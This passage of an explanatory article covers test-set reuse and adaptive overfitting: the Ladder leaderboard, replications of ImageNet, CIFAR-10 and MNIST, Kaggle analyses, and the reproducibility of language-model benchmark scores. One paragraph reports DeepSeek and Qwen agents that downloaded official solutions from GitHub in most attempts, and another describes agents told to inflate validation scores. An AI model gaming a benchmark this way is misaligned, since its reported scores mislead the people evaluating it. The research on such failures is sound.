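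Few researchers submit random answers, but a developer who tries 400 small changes, keeps the ones that raised the score and combines them is following much the same procedure, without intending to cheat. If some of the changes have real effects, the final score reflects both real progress and luck.

### What theorists proved about adaptive questions

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) studied this as a general problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst with a sample of n items asks a series of questions, each about the population average of some quantity, such as a model's error rate. Each question may depend on earlier answers. The problem is to find how large the sample must be to answer k questions to a fixed precision. The table leaves out constants and smaller factors.

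| Questions and answers | Sample size grows with | Value for a million questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact sample averages | log k | 14 |
| Adaptive questions, exact sample averages | k | 1,000,000 |
| Adaptive questions, averages with random noise added | √k | 1,000 |

Less accurate answers help because they can hide the individual items in the data. Dwork and colleagues took this idea from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any single item in the data hardly changes the probability of any output. Feedback from such a procedure carries little information about particular items, so nobody can use it to fit a model to them. Dwork and colleagues proved that if an analysis is differentially private, the quantities it selects have nearly the same average in the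 sample as in the population.

In the voting example, suppose the leaderboard adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to every score. The attacker then often reverses the wrong sets, and the final vote scores about 51.5% instead of 56%. But honest developers also receive scores that are typically off by a point or two.

Dwork and colleagues also found a method that can answer exponentially many adaptive questions, but its running time grows with the number of possible items, which makes it impractical for data such as images. A faster method works if the analyst asks k questions in r rounds and adapts only between rounds. The sample must then grow in proportion to r · log k.

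Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that the √k in the table is close to the best possible. With n items, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions. The result assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as much of cryptography does. If each item has about n² attributes, the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing power.

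Steinke and Ullman's proof adapts a technique for tracing pirated films. A studio hides different marks in each customer's copy so that it can trace an illegal copy to whoever leaked it. Their imaginary analyst hides similar marks in the questions, works out from the answers which items are in the sample, and then asks a question on which those items are unrepresentative. This analyst already knows the population and is trying to cause a failure. The theorem therefore limits what a leaderboard can guarantee against every possible user, but we can infer little from it about a typical user.

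### The Ladder

A leaderboard has an easier job than answering every question, because its readers mainly want to know the best result so far. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* reports only that. The organisers choose a margin η and measure each submission's error rate on the hidden items. If it is lower than the last published figure by more than η, they publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise they publish the old figure again. Here is an invented example with a margin of one point:

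| Submission | Error on the hidden items | Must be below | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | – | 24% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 22.7% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 23.6% | 22% | 23% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 22% | 22% |

Developers do not find out that submission 2 did slightly better than submission 1, or that submission 4 did worse than submission 3.

This makes the list of possible models short enough for the union bound. The published figure can fall only about 1/η times, or 100 times with a margin of one point. Anyone who knows which submissions lowered it, and to what value, can reconstruct all the feedback. There are at most about (k/η)^(1/η) such histories, and each determines what the developer would submit next. Applying the union bound to all of them gives a total error of roughly

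√(ln(k/η) / 2ηn) + η.

The first term is the sampling error over the list, and the second comes from the coarse reporting. A smaller margin reduces the second term but increases the first. With the best η, the error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). It again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, even though developers may adapt to every published figure.

Because the error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of test items, halving it takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for models fixed in advance. A randomised version in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reduces the factor of eight to a little under six. The guarantee is also weak at ordinary sizes, since for 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula only puts the published best score within about 16 points of the true one.

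Their tests are more encouraging. They used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, requiring a submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between the two. They ran the voting attack against 4,000 hidden labels. With Kaggle's scoring, the attacker's apparent accuracy rose steadily with the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the error stayed within what chance would produce among that many random submissions. Under the Ladder, the attacker learns something only when a submission sets a record. Even without a margin, only about seven of 400 random submissions do so on average, which is too few for the vote to work well.

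They also used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this is evidence that the Ladder does no harm but not that it was needed.

The Ladder limits what a participant can learn through each account, so someone can get around it by using several. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a participant with ten accounts would require a test set ten times as large.

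### One bit of feedback for automated researchers

AI agents that do machine learning research can try far more models than a human team, so limiting their feedback matters more. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested an even stricter Ladder that tells the agent only whether its latest model beat the previous best, and stops after a fixed number of submissions or improvements. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the score is within 2.4 points of the truth at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh. The margin widens because there are about 14 million possible histories of yes and no answers by the seventh improvement.

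The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Agents that got yes/no feedback did as well as or slightly better on fresh data than agents that saw full scores. At least on these tasks, exact scores were of little use to honest developers.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a related rule for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, a language model proposes several changes and is told only which one, if any, the evaluator adopted. The evaluator requires stronger evidence as the run goes on because the number of possible histories keeps growing. With 10,000 test items, eight proposals a round, and old and new versions that differ on 10% of the items, their formula implies that the evaluator can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2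 points in the first round. By round 100, after five adopted changes, an improvement must be about 3.1 points for the evaluator to detect it reliably.

They tested the rule on a small language model that tuned a forest-type classifier over 200 rounds. Under rules that copied existing self-improvement systems or used weaker statistical checks, up to 20.7% of the adopted changes were not real improvements. Their own rule adopted no such changes, and the final classifiers were within 0.04 points of the best.

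### Why ordinary research may do less damage

The theorems cover the worst case, and overfitting appears milder in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt offer one explanation. If researchers use test scores only to check whether their method clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves, even when the leaderboard publishes every score exactly.

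*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proved that the largest error an attacker can produce shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. For a moderate number of submissions, it falls with the square root of the number of answers. ImageNet's usual task has 1,000 categories, so the largest error there could be around thirty times smaller than on a yes/no test.

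Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods are also easy to describe. A researcher may have seen hundreds of scores, but the resulting method is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a network type and a training schedule. There are few short descriptions, so the union bound over them is small. To test this, they had one agent develop a model using validation scores, compressed its method into at most 32 tokens (a few dozen words or abbreviations), and gave that summary to a new agent that had only the training data. The new agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

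They then gave agents the validation items and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. In all 38, a new agent working from a short summary failed to match the inflated score. It also failed in six of the other 64 cases. These results fit the explanation, although the formal bound for summaries of this length is very loose.

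### Many ways to be the best

Blum and Hardt's explanation assumes a single ranking, but language models can be ranked in many ways. One user may care mostly about coding and another about translation, and a model that is far from the best overall may be the best for either of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026) worked out how this affects the Ladder's protection in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

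Take three models with these error rates on two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If they arrive in this order and the leaderboard tracks only the average, C sets no record and its developer learns nothing. But if readers can weight the tasks as they like, C is the best model for anyone who cares only about task 2, so the leaderboard has to publish its result. With more criteria, more submissions can be best for somebody, and each published result reveals information about the test items.

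In general, suppose there are d criteria and write R_j(f) for the error of model f on criterion j. A reader chooses weights w_j that add up to 1. After t submissions, the leaderboard should give the lowest weighted error so far,

V_t(w) = min over s ≤ t of Σ_j w_j · R_j(f_s).

Let n* be the smallest test set with which some method of reporting can keep these figures accurate for k adaptive submissions, whatever weights the readers choose. For a fixed level of accuracy and confidence, Allouah and Duchi proved that

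- n* = Θ(log k) for any fixed number of criteria d
- n* = Θ(√k) once d ≥ C · log k

Θ means "grows in proportion to", and C is a constant. With a handful of criteria, the data the Ladder needs still grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions, k, but it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the leaderboard needs as much data as it would to answer every adaptive question. For a million submissions, log k is only about 14.

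The proof relies on the number of models that can each be best by a clear margin, under their own weightings, growing exponentially with d. An analyst can encode an arbitrary question in each of these models. Since each is the best for some weighting, the leaderboard has to publish a figure for it, and that figure answers the question. Steinke and Ullman's limit then applies. The √k dependence remains even if the leaderboard publishes only the name of an approximately best model and no scores.

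Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real language-model benchmarks. For each, they chose two existing models that tend to fail on different questions and generated thousands of "routers", each of which uses a random rule to send every question to one model or the other. They then used the leaderboard's feedback to build a final router that followed the majority of the promising ones, much as in the yes/no example. The attack took 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the other three benchmarks.

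They compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the leaderboard published a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, it published the router's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The table gives the share of 250 trials that ended with a false winner, meaning a final router that ranked first among the real models on the reused items but not on held-out ones.

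| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Overall records only | Task-level scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 61.2% | 100.0% |
| Average | | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router came first on the held-out items in any trial, so every win was false. Much of the difference comes from how much information was released. On HELM Lite, almost no random routers set an overall record, but the leaderboard published task-level scores for about 13,000 of them.

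Reporting only records was not safe either. Unlike the Ladder, this leaderboard published any new record, however slight. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with overall records and 66.8% with task-level scores. A larger margin would reduce both further but would also hide more real improvements. They propose a *Frontier Ladder*, which adds noise and publishes a model's task-level scores only if they clearly improve on the best result under some weighting. It cannot avoid the √k penalty when there are many criteria.

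The attack was deliberate and used thousands of submissions to fairly small test sets, so Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary model development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided the design of later models, then check whether the gains persist on fresh data.

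## What happened when researchers rebuilt heavily used test sets?

Theory gives a bound on how far scores on a reused test set can drift from models' true performance, but measuring the actual drift requires new test items of the same kind. If developers had adapted their models to the old items, the models should do worse on the new ones. The latest models should lose the most, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

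### New pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

A model's error rate on a new test set can differ from the old one for several reasons at once. With R̂ for the measured error rate and R for the population's, as before,

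R̂_new − R̂_old = (R_old − R̂_old) + (R_new − R_old) + (R̂_new − R_new).

- R_old − R̂_old is adaptive overfitting, the amount by which the old test set flatters the model.
- R_new − R_old is distribution shift, which arises if the new pictures come from a harder or easier population.
- R̂_new − R_new is chance, which is at most about one point either way for 10,000 images.

Recht and colleagues tried to keep the new data similar to the old by repeating the original procedure. For CIFAR-10, they drew candidates from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the images, as students had done for the original test set. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same years. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for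 small paid tasks, checked the candidates, as they had for the original. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

The team then ran published models from a decade of research on them. Here are a few, with accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1, 1 |
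| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and where it did, the models had scored close together on the original images. For example, PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the original ImageNet images and tied with it on the new ones.

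The drops alone might suggest overfitting, but their pattern does not. On CIFAR-10, a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

A model that scored 95% on the old images therefore scores about 88% on the new ones, and a model that scored 90% scores about 79%. The better model's lead grows from 5 points to about 8.5. If that lead had come from years of tuning on the old images, it would have shrunk. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, so leads grew slightly there too.

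A simple model from the same paper explains how harder pictures could produce this pattern without any overfitting. Each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the classifier is more likely to be right the more its skill exceeds the difficulty. With normally distributed difficulties, and the same spread in both test sets,

new accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how much harder the new pictures are. Setting d to 0.45 turns 98.4% into 95.5% and 85.6% into about 73%, very close to the measured values for the best and worst CIFAR-10 models. A weak classifier loses more because more of the pictures are near the limit of its ability. Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. It does mean that a slope above 1 is no proof that newer models are especially robust. The evidence against overfitting is that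 the newest models do not fall below the curve.

Recht and colleagues point out a gap in the argument. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the order of the models and their leads would look the same.

### Why the new ImageNet pictures were harder

Recht and colleagues also re-tuned models and trained them on part of the new data, among other checks, but none of these accounted for the drops. They suspected the step in which people choose the pictures. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who pick it when asked which pictures show a given class. A clear photograph of a throne gets nearly 100%, while one with a throne half hidden in the background gets much less. The team built three new ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates, choosing by selection frequency in different ways:

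| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule for selecting pictures moved the average score by 14 points, about the whole range of accuracies among the neural networks developed after AlexNet. All three test sets contain correctly labelled pictures, so accuracy on ImageNet depends heavily on a selection detail that few users of the benchmark would think about.

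The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 of the original images, yet models scored almost 12 points lower on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that most of this drop came from the matching itself.

They compare matching the two sets of pictures to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that came up heads every time, about one in a thousand. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but on the next flip about half of them will land tails. Similarly, only about ten workers judged each candidate picture, so some mediocre pictures were selected at high rates by luck. Flickr's unfiltered results contain many mediocre pictures, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered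 theirs, so luck raised the new pictures' selection rates more.

Engstrom and colleagues solve a simplified version exactly. With n workers per image and a particular spread of true frequencies, a fraction n/(n + 4) of the matched images resemble ImageNet's, and the rest resemble unfiltered Flickr pictures. That fraction is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

They then asked 40 new workers about each image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the supposedly matched set was harder. After correcting for this and for the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop were unexplained. When they repeated the matching on the original team's data with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

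The correction also weakens one of the arguments against overfitting. The slope for ImageNet falls from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so gains on the old images are no longer clearly larger on the new ones. They still carry over in full, which is hard to reconcile with strong adaptive overfitting. The remaining 3.6-point gap could come from mild overfitting, other differences between the images, or bias that the correction missed, since some workers are stricter than others. The analysis does not cover CIFAR-10, where students chose the images.

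The new images may not be harder for people. In a small test on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people classified the new images that were hardest for models about as accurately as the corresponding old ones.

### The lost MNIST digits

The dispute over ImageNet arose because nobody could be sure that the new pictures matched the old ones. MNIST offered a cleaner test. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time had trouble with larger files, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost digits from the original collection of handwriting by high school students and Census Bureau employees.

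The published recipe was vague about how to crop, shrink and centre the digits. Yadav and Bottou therefore wrote a first version of their program, found the training images that best matched the official ones, and studied the remaining differences to correct the program, using only training images for these adjustments. As a check, they tested a neural network, which had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on their reconstruction of the same digits.

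They then tested models on the 50,000 digits that no developer had seen. These are error rates in per cent, for models trained on the official training set:

| Model | Official 10,000 digits | Lost 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 |
| Small neural network | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
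| Best entry from an online challenge | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Error rates were consistently higher on the lost digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points in this list. Because the original error rates were so low, these are relative increases of about a tenth to two-fifths. The ranking stayed almost the same. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 change places in this list, and their scores are too close to separate. The best settings for nearest neighbours and support vector machines on the official digits were also the best on the lost ones.

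Yadav and Bottou explain the difference between scores and rankings by the advantage of *pairing*, which means testing two models on the same items. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 errors made only by the first and 10 only by the second. Researchers who make many such comparisons need stronger evidence for each, but this one would still hold with 95% confidence as part of a series of 4,545. The first classifier's own error rate becomes uncertain much sooner. After 50 experiments the estimate is 2% ± 0.5%, a range that includes the second classifier's 1.7%. The calculation assumes that researchers chose the comparisons in advance, so it shows why rankings should last longer than scores but does not guarantee that they survive adaptive tuning.

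### A hidden test set in every Kaggle contest

Three image benchmarks are a narrow sample, and rebuilding a test set takes a lot of work. Kaggle contests already include a fresh test set, because the company keeps a random part of each contest's test items private and uses it for the final ranking. Until the contest ends, competitors see only their scores on the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

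The researchers looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 33 of them, private scores rose with public scores across all submissions. The exception was a contest to recognise floor surfaces from a robot's sensor data, whose organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set were not comparable samples.

Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues examined the top 10% separately. In two of the four largest contests, public and private accuracy differed by about a percentage point, but the public score was higher in one and lower in the other. Two smaller contests with weak test sets had large gaps. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had only 90 items in the public part of its test set.

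They also calculated how often a random division of the same test items would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. In most of the large contests, gaps were bigger than chance would explain, especially for the top submissions, as would be expected from mild overfitting. But the calculation assumes that each submission has its own random split, while all the submissions in a contest share one. Also, with about 200,000 test items, even a tiny systematic difference is statistically significant. Gaps that might be due to overfitting were typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

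Individual contests can depart sharply from the average. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of contests, also finds that public and private scores usually move together. But it describes one contest in which teams reached near-perfect public scores with tweaks that did not carry over to the private test data. When the private scores came out, some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, and teams that had avoided the tweaks rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

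### Why so little overfitting?

Researchers have scored far more models on ImageNet than the voting attack needed, so something must have protected it. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers respond mainly to clear gains, but nobody has directly tested this on the history of a benchmark. Recht and colleagues thought their data fitted another explanation at least as well, that standard training methods produce only a limited variety of models.

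Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured that variety. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

of the images. For 66 ImageNet models, this averages 62% over all pairs, but the real figure was 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

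Similarity helps because similar models' test scores tend to be off by similar amounts in the same direction. Suppose that model A's test score is very close to its true accuracy, and that models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Then only the other 15% of images can make B's score misleading. The union bound ignores this overlap.

With 50,000 images and models that are right about three-quarters of the time, the standard calculation is that researchers can test about 257,000 models chosen in advance before one of the scores is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the 85% agreement between models raises that number about fourfold. Also assuming that every model gets a set of easy images right and makes independent mistakes on the rest raises it to about 100 million, though ImageNet models fit that assumption only roughly. When developers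 choose models after seeing scores, the benefit of similarity depends on how varied their possible choices are, which is harder to measure. But Mania and colleagues found that 20 models picked at random from an automated search, which used earlier results to choose its next designs, agreed on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, by Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, proves that more possible answers leave less room to overfit. The paper also describes a deliberate attempt to overfit ImageNet, starting from an ordinary model with about 75% accuracy. Random guesses among 1,000 classes carry little information, so the best attack considered only the model's two highest-ranked answers for each image, which made the task similar to a yes/no test. With 5,000 submissions, the attack inflated the score by about 3 points. On a yes/no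 test of the same size, the simple voting attack would gain about 10. A researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes each and also showed little overfitting. The explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of them.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

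Developers are supposed to choose settings such as the learning rate on a *validation set*, a separate group of examples, and use the test set only for the final score, but many do not. For instance, ImageNet's official test labels are secret, so researchers commonly tune on its public validation images and report scores on the same images.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of choosing a model by its test score. They used two image benchmarks and three language tasks from the GLUE collection, with eight neural networks for each. They did 30 runs per network on each task, and in each run they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets and trained the network with 30 random combinations of settings. This produced 36,000 models in total. Within each run, they compared the test score of the model that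 did best on the validation set with that of the model that did best on the test set.

| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation (points) | Networks (of 8) that climb if they alone tune on test data | Networks that climb if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 5 | 1 |
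| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Tuning on test data raised the average score of all 40 networks, and by less on larger datasets, as the theory would suggest. When every network was tuned this way, the rankings stayed almost the same and the winner never changed. The two networks that climbed a place overtook rivals within 0.3 points of them, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. When only one network at a time was tuned on test data and the others on validation data, 18 of the 40 rose at least one place.

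Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild because, for 35 of the 40 networks, it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That comparison slightly understates the inflation's importance, since inflation, unlike random variation, does not average out over many runs. Their search was also weak. It tried settings at random, and a researcher who learns from each result could overfit more. Every network got 30 attempts, but research groups differ in how many they can run. On CIFAR-10 the networks were so far apart that the experiment could hardly have changed their order.

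On leaderboards for predicting drug properties, some entries have benefited more than others from the reuse of test sets. The Therapeutics Data Commons has 22 tasks, all with public test sets, on how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a compound and whether the compound is toxic. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) audited the leading entries. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the auditors showed that a single model deliberately tuned on the test data climbed into the top ranks. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) reports that the audit also found results that could not be reproduced, data leakage, and entries whose developers had let the test sets influence their choices.

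Koleiev's test-tuned model competed against others that had not all been tuned the same way. Under those conditions, nearly half of Fregonara's networks rose in the rankings. The datasets are also small, ranging from 578 to 13,130 molecules according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026), and only some of these are test items. The leaders' scores may therefore be close enough for a little inflation to reorder them. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers who tune on test data should say so and compare their results only with others obtained in the same way. Readers can't make that comparison from a leaderboard that doesn't record how entrants tuned their models.

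### Rankings that replicate and scores that do not

Researchers can use a new test set from the same source to check whether trained models keep their ranking on similar data. With ImageNot, they retrain the methods on quite different data and check whether the ranking of methods still holds. Salaudeen and Hardt made ImageNot as unlike ImageNet as possible, apart from its size and number of classes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, people curated ImageNet carefully, whereas ImageNot contains images from a noisy web crawl, chosen only because the text around them resembled a class name.

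As Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, the study trained six algorithms from scratch on ImageNot. Their accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, but they ranked in the same order, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount. The six were landmarks in the history of ImageNet, so the result is weaker evidence about methods whose accuracy differs by a fraction of a point.

In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from such studies that rankings generally replicate to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. Hardt therefore regards rankings rather than scores as the main scientific product of benchmarks. On this view, other researchers can expect to replicate the finding that method A beats method B on ImageNet, but a figure such as 83% accuracy for method A describes its performance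 on one set of pictures.

There is a partial counterexample even for ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) kept the pictures but collected new labels, because many images show several things and the original label names only one. Scores on the old and new labels rose closely together among the less accurate half of the models. The link weakened among the better models, and some recent gains on the old labels carried over less well. The better models had probably learned in part to predict which of several reasonable labels the original process would have chosen. A rebuilt test set that repeats the original labelling process, as Recht's did, could easily fail to reveal this.

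Outside image classification the evidence is thinner, and the Hopper experiments in reinforcement learning gave different rankings on two versions of one task. Hardt ties the stability of the ImageNet years to conditions that have since changed:

- **Known training data.** Researchers trained their models on the same labelled images. Language models train on huge, loosely filtered collections of web text, so nobody outside the developer knows how much material resembling the test a model has seen. A worse model can rank higher because it was better prepared. Hardt suggests training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before testing it.
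- **One task.** ImageNet ranked models by how well they did one thing. A benchmark for language models often combines many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.
- **Reliable answers.** People could say what a picture showed. Where models do better than the people who would grade them, researchers have begun to use other models as judges, and these favour their own answers. Statistical corrections based on a few human labels help, but when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels.

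## Can a language model's benchmark score be reproduced?

Other groups can download and run an image classifier such as AlexNet, but many language models exist only on a company's computers. A researcher can send text to the model and get text back, but cannot keep a copy of the model. To repeat a score, a second group has to match everything in this table, all of which can change without an announcement.

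| What to match | What it covers | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs them | The company runs an updated or cheaper copy under the old name |
| Prompt | The wording of the task and any standing instructions | A software update rewrites the instructions |
| Sampling settings | How randomly the model picks its words, and how long an answer may be | The company changes a default that the researcher never set |
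| Harness | The software that presents tasks to the model, runs it and scores the output | Its developers release a new version |
| Tools | The search engines, editors and computers an agent works with | A website changes, or the computer has less memory |
| Grader | The program or model that marks the answers | The company alters or withdraws the grading model |

### Changes behind an unchanged name

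Providers often change models without notice, whether for safety, to save money or to suit new infrastructure, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) investigated how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, the study requested a single token (a word or part of a word) from 189 model services run by ten providers and recorded the probabilities behind the choice. These probabilities should barely change if the model stays the same.

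They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the services. Two providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not share details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but a company that hosts such a model still decides how to run it. The method detects changes but does not measure how much they would affect a benchmark score.

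Harnesses and tools change too. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular coding harnesses. In their early experiments, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Scores can also vary with computing resources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

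### Identical runs, different scores

Scores vary even if nothing in the table changes, because a model normally picks each token with some randomness. The *temperature* setting controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested whether scores can be reproduced on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, where automated tests check the agent's code. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and temperature 0 did not narrow the gap. Even at temperature 0, tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how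 the computer groups requests, can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

An agent's early choices affect everything it does afterward. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then searched a single file for the relevant code and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Temperature 0 also cut the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore get a different score and still be unable to repeat it.

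Scores can vary far more for agents that use many outside tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same model 23 times on the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tool use. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The small number of tasks explains much of this. If the tasks in a run succeeded or failed independently of one another, the standard deviation could be at most

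√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 0.047, or 4.7 points,

and it would be lower if some tasks were always easy and others always hard. The measured 5.4 is above that limit. With 23 runs the excess could be chance, but it could also mean that something in certain runs, such as an outage or a changed model, affected many tasks at once.

### The agent's variation and the grader's

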